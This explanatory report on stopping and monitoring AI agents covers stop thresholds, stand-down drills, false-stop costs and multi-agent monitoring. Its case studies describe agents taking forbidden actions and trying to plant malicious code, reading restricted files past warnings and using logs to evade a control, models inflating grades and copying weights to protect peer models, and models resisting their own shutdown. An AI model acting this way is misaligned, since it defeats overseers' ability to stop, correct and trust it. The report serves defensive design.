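Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a fairly quick stop in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took forbidden actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. After detecting unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, though an hour would have been much too slow for Knight. It found no harm in the outside world, but one agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and failed only because a maintainer refused it.

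### Stop and review thresholds

Part of the response time goes on deciding whether an alert is serious. A company can shorten this by deciding beforehand what will trigger a stop. Raftari suggests having software estimate, throughout a run, the probability that the agent will soon cross a forbidden boundary. The estimate would draw on six signs of trouble:

- repeated failure at the task
- attempts to probe the limits of the environment
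- unexpected contact with outside systems
- communication with other runs
- a change in the agent's access rights
- a loss of monitoring data

The response then depends on two thresholds. If the estimated risk is above the higher one, the control system blocks the action and ends all related runs. If the risk is between the two, the system pauses the run until an independent reviewer has examined it. With thresholds of 5% and 30%, for example, a run with an estimated risk of 12% would pause, and one at 35% would stop.

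Raftari wants companies to set the thresholds before the run starts, so that people can't raise one because they want to finish an experiment, and to test them for both needless stops and missed incidents. But Raftari has not tested the scheme or fitted the probability model to data, and few companies have recorded enough incidents to do so. For now, a company would do better to apply exact limits to anything it can count and use estimated risk only for cases that require judgement. For example, it could stop all payments when the day's total exceeds the total of approved invoices.

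### Where a stop can act

An agent's work depends on several systems, and a company can interrupt any of them. Each leaves something running:

| Where the stop acts | What it does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Prevents the agent from getting new decisions from the model | Programs it has already started, scheduled jobs, and agents that use another model |
| Harness | Ends the loop that carries out the model's choices | Background programs, and agents running in other harnesses |
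| Credentials | Makes services refuse the agent's new requests | Requests a service has already accepted, and access through other credentials the agent has found or created |
| Network | Cuts the agent off from outside systems | Work on its own machine, and jobs it has already sent elsewhere |
| Computing power | Halts everything on the machine | Copies on other machines, and jobs it has already sent elsewhere |

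Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the company also has to check whether the payment is still pending. Gulf News reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in August that ending agents' processes may not be enough in an emergency. A company may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models.

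It makes sense to block the invoice agent's bank token first, because that immediately prevents new payments. The company can then cut the network connection and stop the harness. Switching off the machine too early may erase whatever was in memory, including evidence of which other agents were involved.

Law professor Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that this division of control among many parties makes AI agents harder to stop than older machines. He had two language models classify reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody had stopped the system. In cases involving agents where a stop would have been possible, the technical means were usually missing, whereas for harms such as false information it was mostly the authority to act. The 80% probably overstates the problem, because a system that someone stops early may never cause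 enough harm to be reported.

Lawmakers have mostly focused on the companies that develop the models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Halting a model would not cancel a payment already waiting at a bank. Perez proposes a broader duty to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where someone can halt it. Only seven of the forty laws and other instruments he surveyed contained binding requirements on stopping.

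### Protecting the stop control

The agent must not be able to disable the stop control, whatever the stop acts on. Raftari recommends running stop controls on separate infrastructure, under identities that the agent cannot use. If the invoice agent has administrator rights on the machine that hosts its stop button, it could disable the button.

One way to reduce this risk is to make the agent's permission expire. In Raftari's design, the enforcement point refuses every action unless the agent has an "authorization lease". Suppose each lease lasts 60 seconds and a separate system renews it. The company can stop the agent by halting renewals, and the enforcement point will refuse its requests after at most 60 seconds. The agent cannot prolong its access by ignoring or blocking a message. But a fault in the renewal system would stop every agent that depends on it, so the company needs a backup.

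The system must also verify who is ordering a stop. Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. Perez points out that even this arrangement can fail, either because nobody presses the button or because someone presses it needlessly. In February 2026, riders passed a man trapped in an escalator near Boston for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. A needless stop can injure people on the steps.

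A thief who could forge a stop order could shut down a company's invoice agents at the end of the month, or halt the monitor before stealing money. Requiring each order to be signed and to contain an unpredictable number, like the proofs in DPoP, would prevent this unless the thief also had the key. But elaborate checks may take too long in an emergency. A company could let any authenticated employee pause a single agent, but require a second person's approval to stop the whole system. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a forged restart order could reactivate a dangerous agent.

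### Whether agents obey

External controls would matter less if agents always stopped when told to. In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations during a cybersecurity test run by the AI security company Irregular. Raftari reports that Google said the model stopped in all three cases, but only after it had gained access.

Irregular's later experiment, described in Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* (2026), had less reassuring results. Four models each made 30 attempts at a task in which a restricted file offered a shortcut. When an agent tried to read the file, software withheld the contents and showed a notice asking the agent not to read it. In 107 of the 120 runs, the agent kept trying and got the information. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did so every time, after an average of about six warnings per run.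 In a second version, the software ended the run immediately, but later agents could read a log of why earlier runs had ended. Agents based on all four models eventually used that log to find a way past the control.

These agents had few safeguards, and nobody had told them beforehand that the file was off limits. The 107 runs still show that a company cannot rely on a polite notice as a control. They don't measure how often an agent would resist shutdown, because a request to leave one file alone is different from an order to shut down. The second version is also a reason to keep records of past stops where agents can't read them, since each record can help the next agent avoid being stopped.

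### Stand-down drills

A company can test its stop controls before an emergency. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill. Someone orders the agents to stop, and the company checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access its systems. The article argues that agents should have no access to real systems until they pass this drill.

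Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill of this kind for companies that run broadband networks. Adapted to a team of invoice agents, it would work like this:

1. An employee gives the agents several harmless tasks in test accounts. One leaves a message waiting to go to a supplier, and another schedules a dummy payment for later.
2. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agents' permission.
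3. Someone checks the test bank and the mail server to see whether the payment or the message went out anyway.
4. The checker tries each of the agents' credentials to confirm that it no longer works.
5. The checker looks for tasks that one agent had handed to another, and confirms that those have stopped too.
6. Finally, the checker confirms that the logs recorded the order and everything the agents did afterwards.

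Steps 3 to 5 must rely on evidence from outside the agents' own software. Tsipursky warns that a green light on a dashboard is not enough. Eurasia Review's article describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose screen confirms a stop while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

Such handovers are the main reason to test agents as a group. An invoice agent may stop correctly when it works alone, but in a team it may already have asked a second agent to make the payment. The second agent has its own credentials and may never receive the order to stop. In the Hugging Face incident, agents also shared credentials they had found, so revoking only the credentials the company had issued to one agent would not have stopped the others. A drill should therefore send the stop order while agents are passing work and credentials to one another.

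Tsipursky proposes a separate test in which an agent summarises a document containing a hidden instruction. A company could combine this test with a stand-down drill by including a document that claims management has cancelled the stop. If the agents resume work, they are accepting orders from a document that has no authority to give them.

Passing drills is limited evidence that a stop procedure works. After 30 drills without a failure, the stop could still fail about one time in ten. Capable agents may also recognise a drill and behave differently in a real emergency, and they have little reason to resist being stopped during a harmless task. Technical controls are easier to test than an agent's compliance, because a properly revoked credential stops working whether or not the agent complies.

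Few companies seem ready for such a test. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. Companies could check these self-assessments by running a drill.

### The cost of false stops

A company that stops its agents at every alarm will lose a lot of work, because many of the alarms will be false. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. If the invoice agent stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. The company can prevent this by having the bank reject a second payment with the same invoice number.

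Stopping only the faulty agent is less disruptive than stopping the whole system. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for isolating individual agents, told IT Brew that shutting down a whole system over one faulty agent is like closing an assembly plant because one machine has failed. A company can stop one agent only if it has separated that agent's access from the others' beforehand. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez notes that full access did not return until 1 July.

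Whether to stop at once, ask a person or carry on depends on the costs of each. Suppose that a fraudulent payment costs €50,000, stopping the invoice agent needlessly costs €500, and pausing it for a clerk's review costs €20. If p is the probability of fraud and the clerk catches a share d of frauds, the expected costs in euros are:

- carry on: 50,000p
- stop at once: 500(1 − p)
- pause for review: 20 + 50,000p(1 − d)

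The cheapest choice then depends heavily on how good the clerk is:

| Share of frauds the clerk catches | Carry on if the probability is below | Pause for review if it is between | Stop at once if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04% | 0.04% and 96% | 96% |
| 60% | 0.07% | 0.07% and 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 14% | 0.3% | 0.3% and 1.1% | 1.1% |

The costs are invented, and the calculations assume that the clerk never rejects an honest payment. The last two rows use roughly the rates at which Yan's participants blocked overreaching actions and Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Review by a perfect clerk is worth its cost at almost any level of risk. If the clerk catches only 14% of frauds, review is worthwhile only in a narrow range of risks, and a risk of just over 1% is enough to justify stopping without asking.

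If one in 1,000 messages is an attack, a single alarm from the Sentinel prototype would mean about a 0.7% probability of an attack. In all three rows, the best response would be to pause and ask a clerk. Asking a person to confirm alarms this weak is reasonable, but the clerk has to do more than click "approve". Raftari says reviewers need the evidence behind an alarm, enough time to examine it and the authority to refuse. A company can test whether reviewers use these by secretly adding forbidden requests to the queue and counting how many they reject.

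The pause should begin before the clerk looks, so that a slow answer delays the agent's work but doesn't let the payment through. A person can then decide whether to restart the agent. Raftari argues that a restart should require both evidence that the company has fixed the cause and a supervised attempt to break the new controls. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests a day after rebuilding Artifactory in July 2026, and within days its agents had found a new way onto the internet.

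## Who monitors the monitors: proposals for agents that watch each other

AI agents need monitors because they act fast, read text that an attacker may have written, and run on models that nobody can fully verify. The same is true of a monitoring agent, so it needs a monitor too, and if that monitor is also an agent, it needs another. A company has to end this chain, either by having the monitors watch one another or by making the last monitor something other than an agent, such as a fixed program or a person.

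The regress is less serious if each level has an easier job than the one below it. The invoice agent's monitor has to judge whether a payment is fraudulent. A program watching that monitor could check that it has given a verdict on every payment, which takes no judgement. But the program would not detect wrong verdicts, and some writers hope that other agents would.

### Yampolskiy's case against reliable monitoring

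The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that neither people nor AI can reliably monitor a sufficiently advanced AI. He considers such systems impossible to explain, predict or control. AI Alignment Network's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* reports that his 2024 paper, *On monitorability of AI*, bases the case against AI monitors mainly on the difficulty of predicting an AI system's new abilities. If no one foresees an ability, a monitor can't check for it until the system has used it.

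Yampolskiy has considered several kinds of AI monitor, including narrow programs that look for unusual behaviour and gatekeepers that check everything entering or leaving a system. He warns that the monitoring software could itself become uncontrollable, particularly if it has to be more capable than the AI it watches. In that case, adding monitors to watch the monitors would make the problem worse, because each would be more dangerous than the last.

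His argument concerns accurate monitoring of advanced systems, and many companies need much less. A company can stop a payment to an unlisted account without predicting what abilities its invoice agent will develop. The argument applies more directly to a company that expects its monitor to catch behaviour nobody has seen before. OpenAI was in that position in the summer of 2026, when its agents began organising themselves through a software store.

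### Yamakawa's immune system for AI agents

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and a director of the AI Alignment Network, replied to Yampolskiy in February 2026 in the essay *Does an AI Society Need an Immune System?* He uses "AI society" to mean many agents that interact without human involvement. He accepts Yampolskiy's conclusions and does not claim that monitoring can be perfect. He argues that people survive far better with an immune system than without one, even though it misses some infections.

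Yamakawa sorts the objections to monitoring by what happens to them when an AI replaces the human monitor:

| Effect of the change | Objections |
|---|---|
| They vanish | People think and react too slowly, and cannot follow what complex AI systems do |
| They weaken | The monitored AI may be more capable than its monitor, its workings are hard to inspect, and there may be too many agents to watch |
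| They remain | Nobody can predict new abilities, an AI may behave well until it is powerful enough not to, and a model may contain a hidden backdoor that no test can find |

Even for the last group, he thinks AI monitors would do much better than people, because they could detect harmful behaviour soon after it began. He therefore wants monitors to focus on detection rather than prediction. He also wants many agents to watch one another, so that no single monitor has to be more capable than all the rest. If enough of them flagged the same agent, the network would slow it down, isolate it or shut it off. The other monitors would also catch any monitor that went wrong.

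The AI Alignment Network's design has four layers. Sensors beside the agents look for unusual behaviour, and local guardians can isolate an agent immediately. Regional hubs vote on harder cases, and a global layer shares what the others have learned. The design target for the whole response is 15 to 30 seconds, but the project's first practical test covers only the detection of collusion between agents that assess insurance claims. The AI Alignment Network hopes to deploy the full system over ten years.

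Using AI monitors does not remove Yamakawa's first group of objections as completely as he suggests. An AI monitor can still be too slow, as the Sentinel prototype was at nine seconds per message. It may also have to report its verdicts to a person who cannot check them. And fast detection does not help when the first harmful act is irreversible. If a payment leaves the bank after 20 seconds, a response that takes 15 to 30 seconds will sometimes come too late.

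The voting method lets the regional hubs reach the same decision in one to three seconds even if an attacker controls some of them. Methods of this kind generally need more than two-thirds of the voters to be sound. They guarantee only that the voters agree, so hubs that all run the same model could quickly agree on a wrong verdict.

Mutual monitoring also gives each agent access to the activity of many others. If 100 agents all watched one another, a thief who stole any one agent's credentials could read the activity of the other 99. A thief with enough credentials to win a vote could have the network shut down agents that had done nothing wrong. Assigning fewer monitors to each agent would reduce both risks, but an attacker would then have fewer to deceive.

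The most doubtful part of the proposal is its reliance on standards that emerge from the agents' own interactions. The AI Alignment Network argues that rules imposed by people encourage evasion, and that agents would have more reason to keep rules they had developed among themselves, since they share an interest in a stable society. The network admits that people might not find those rules acceptable, and plans work to make this less likely.

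The agents in the Hugging Face attack also developed shared rules, such as vetoing one another's plans. These rules made the group more orderly but no safer for outsiders. An invoice agent's monitor therefore has to apply the company's payment rules, whatever the agents have agreed among themselves.

### How much safety more monitors add

The AI Alignment Network claims that deceiving all the monitors in a network becomes exponentially harder as their number grows. This is correct if the monitors make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each monitor misses a share *m* of attacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages. With *n* independent monitors:

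- All of them miss an attack with probability mⁿ.
- At least one of them flags a harmless message with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With its better model, Gosmar and Dahl's Sentinel prototype missed 16.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.4% of harmless messages. Three independent monitors with those rates would all miss only about 0.4% of attacks (0.162³). But if one alarm were enough to flag a message, they would wrongly flag about 30% of harmless messages (1 − 0.886³).

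It could reduce the false alarms by acting only when at least two of the three monitors agree. For any error rate *x*, the probability that at least two of three independent monitors make the error is

3x²(1 − x) + x³

With x = 0.114, the network flags 3.6% of harmless messages. With x = 0.162, it misses 7% of attacks, because it now misses an attack whenever two monitors do.

Monitors often find the same attacks difficult, however. Suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses are attacks that all three miss. These shared misses make up a share c = 0.2 × 0.162 = 0.0324 of all attacks. To keep the total miss rate at 0.162, each monitor must independently miss a share q of the remaining attacks:

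q = (0.162 − 0.0324) / (1 − 0.0324) ≈ 0.134

The probability that all three monitors miss an attack is then c + (1 − c)q³, or about 3.5%, which is eight times the probability for independent monitors.

| When the company acts | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks missed if mistakes are independent | Attacks missed if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, on its alarm | 11.4% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
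| Three monitors, on any alarm | 30% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Three monitors, when two agree | 3.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Three monitors, when all agree | 0.1% | 41% | 37% |

Adding monitors cannot bring the miss rate below the share of attacks that all of them miss. Ten monitors with the same shared weakness would still miss about 3.2% of attacks, and acting whenever any one of them raises an alarm would flag 70% of harmless messages. An attacker who can try different messages will look for that weakness, which makes it even riskier to assume that the monitors fail independently.

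Requiring two monitors to agree can still be worthwhile. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, about one alarm in 40 would be real, compared with one in 137 for a single monitor. If an alarm from any one of three monitors were enough, one in 306 would be real. These figures are only illustrative, because the one-fifth is invented and the calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. Monitors are likely to share some false alarms too, for instance when an honest message discusses a security flaw.

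In Gosmar and Dahl's results, the rules and behavioural check caught none of the 81 attacks that the language model missed. They would have caught about 26 if their mistakes had been independent of the model's. Two detectors can therefore work in different ways and still miss the same attacks.

### Whether models judge other models faithfully

The arithmetic also depends on monitors reporting what they find. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would judge another model honestly when doing so would get the other model shut down. Their 2026 conference paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected the other model, although nobody had told them to.

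The models worked as agents for a fictional company. In one task, the model had to grade 20 answers by another agent. Company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a threshold, and the answers deserved a score below it. In other tasks, the model had access to the setting that controlled the shutdown, or had to move or delete files on a server that held the other agent's weights.

Before each task, the model could read a record of its past dealings with the other agent. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes one version of that record, which summarized 47 rounds of trust games and gave the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. By default, both agents belonged to the same model family, and their names made this obvious.

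Models protected the other agent more often when the record was friendly, but they also did so when it had been uncooperative. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly agent in 99.7% of runs, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied the other agent's weights to another server in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argue that the shutdown was wrong. An open refusal is much safer in a monitor than a false report, because the company then knows it has no reliable verdict.

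Both rates measure interference with a shutdown, whereas a monitor's work is closer to grading. The rates also depend on the model version. Other researchers later repeated part of the study with five of the models and mostly found, as before, that the models protected friendlier agents more. But their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it ran that model again.

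The replication also tested whether models were loyal specifically to other AIs. The researchers replaced the agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how often the model protected the agent and the employee. This fits one explanation the original team gave to Fortune (2026), a general aversion to harming others. A monitor with this aversion might be too lenient towards anyone its report could hurt, including a clerk who approves fraudulent payments.

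The experiments suggest not telling a monitor what will happen to the agents it judges. The researchers measured dishonest grading by how much more often a model inflated scores when it knew about the shutdown policy than when the policy did not appear. A company could ask its monitor only whether a payment matches the documents, and let a fixed program decide what happens to the agent. The monitor might still guess the consequences, but it would have less reason to think about them. It also doesn't need a friendly history with the agents it watches, though one would naturally develop in a network of agents that work together.

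It is less clear how often this behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Kahn describes research by Google DeepMind, which found that earlier cases of models protecting themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without such wording. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not contain it. Her team did tell the models to keep working until nothing was left to do and that they needed no permission to complete the task, which may have encouraged them to act on their own.

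Song's team also ran the server tasks in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two harnesses that developers use for real work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. This makes it less likely that the behaviour depended on the team's own test software, though the company and the friendly history were still invented. The weight files were also fake, since real weights would have been too large to use. In 16 runs, agents noticed that the file was almost all zeros, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour.

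Some models also protected the other agent more when they were told that nobody was watching. In one version of the grading task, the instructions said that nobody was monitoring the evaluation. In another version, they warned that the company would review the model's decisions and might retrain or replace an evaluator that broke the rules. A company that announces its tests may therefore trust its monitor more than it should, so test cases need to look like ordinary work.

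The agents in the July incident also failed to report one another, but nobody had given them the job of monitoring, so a designated monitor might have behaved differently. But the investigators' AI agents, which had the job of judging others, had a similar bias towards the agents they were reading about.

A company must also be able to shut down the monitor itself, for instance to replace a faulty version. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with their own shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed not to. The rate varied greatly between models and also depended on how the instruction was worded. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is the natural place for such a rule.

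The presence of other agents may make the problem worse. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs on average when it knew of another agent, but in only 1% without one. Every monitor in a mutual monitoring network knows of others, so the control that stops a monitor has to be outside that monitor's reach, as it does for any other agent.

### Gartner's controls on guardian agents

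Gartner, which promotes guardian agents, accepts that they also need oversight. In a February 2026 market guide, its analysts call for "robust metagovernance controls", meaning controls on the guardian agents themselves. IT Brew reports that these include monitoring guardian agents in real time and keeping timestamped logs of their activity that nobody can change. The analysts warn that without independent safeguards, a supervisory agent could add new errors and weaknesses.

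Real-time monitoring ends the regress only if the new monitor is not another agent. A fixed program could do much of this monitoring. It could check that the guardian has given a verdict on every action, that its settings match the approved release and that it has not contacted an unfamiliar address. Logs also let a person examine the guardian's decisions later, but they help only if someone reviews them.

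A program can also check the guardian's judgement if someone gives the guardian cases with known answers. Suppose a company adds 100 invented attacks to the guardian's queue every week, and the guardian normally catches 84. Chance alone would usually change the weekly result by no more than about seven. If the guardian caught only 60 one week, the program could alert staff without understanding the attacks. This method can detect a guardian that has become worse, but it won't detect one that has always missed a certain kind of attack unless someone thinks to include that kind in the tests.

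Gartner also predicts that by 2029, guardian agents will let more than 70% of companies do without about half of the older security systems that protect their agents' activities. This is hard to reconcile with its call for independent safeguards. Some of those older systems, such as network logs, would be the best check on a guardian agent because no model's judgement can affect what they record. A company that replaced them would save money but could lose its main evidence of what the guardian had done.

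### Monitors from a different vendor

A company can buy its monitor from a firm that does not supply its agents. If the agent's vendor also supplies the monitor, it has a reason to prefer one that raises few alarms about its own product, and an error in its model or updates could affect both the agent and the monitor. The market access rule requires this kind of separation for brokers' risk controls, but the monitors built into Claude Code and Codex lack it.

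Monitors from different vendors may still make the same mistakes, because the vendors may use the same underlying model or have trained separate models on much the same text. The company can measure the overlap by giving both monitors the same test attacks. If each misses 162 of 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, there should be about 26 attacks that both miss. If both miss the same 100 attacks, the second monitor adds much less protection than its own recall suggests.

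A second vendor also needs access to the company's records, so it adds another place where an intruder could steal credentials, as happened at Drift. The protection is probably worth that risk for agents that can move money or change live systems, but probably not for an agent that summarises meetings.

### A person who answers for the monitor

The last way to end the regress is to make a particular person responsible for the monitor. Even in the AI Alignment Network's design, the most serious threats go to humans for judgement. The responsible person would make a few decisions about the monitor: which agents it may stop, which thresholds it uses, who may change it and when to take it out of service. They could not read every verdict, and would be no better than other reviewers at approving hundreds of actions a day.

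The market access rule offers a precedent by requiring a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's risk controls every year. Someone who has to certify a monitor has a reason to ask for its miss rate, the results of the hidden tests and evidence that the stop control works, although a signature alone wouldn't make the monitor more accurate. That information should come from staff or outsiders who did not build or sell the monitor.

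The person responsible for the monitor needs authority over it, or the company will only have someone to blame. If the vendor can change the monitor's model overnight, that person needs the right to refuse the change or switch the monitor off. To avoid the kind of uncertainty OpenAI's staff faced in June 2026, the company should also name a deputy and tell both people beforehand that they may stop the agents without asking anyone.

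They also have to decide what the agents may do while the monitor is off. For the invoice agent, the safest arrangement is to have the fixed program that holds the bank token refuse all payments until the monitor is working again. If suppliers cannot wait that long, clerks can pay the most urgent invoices by hand.
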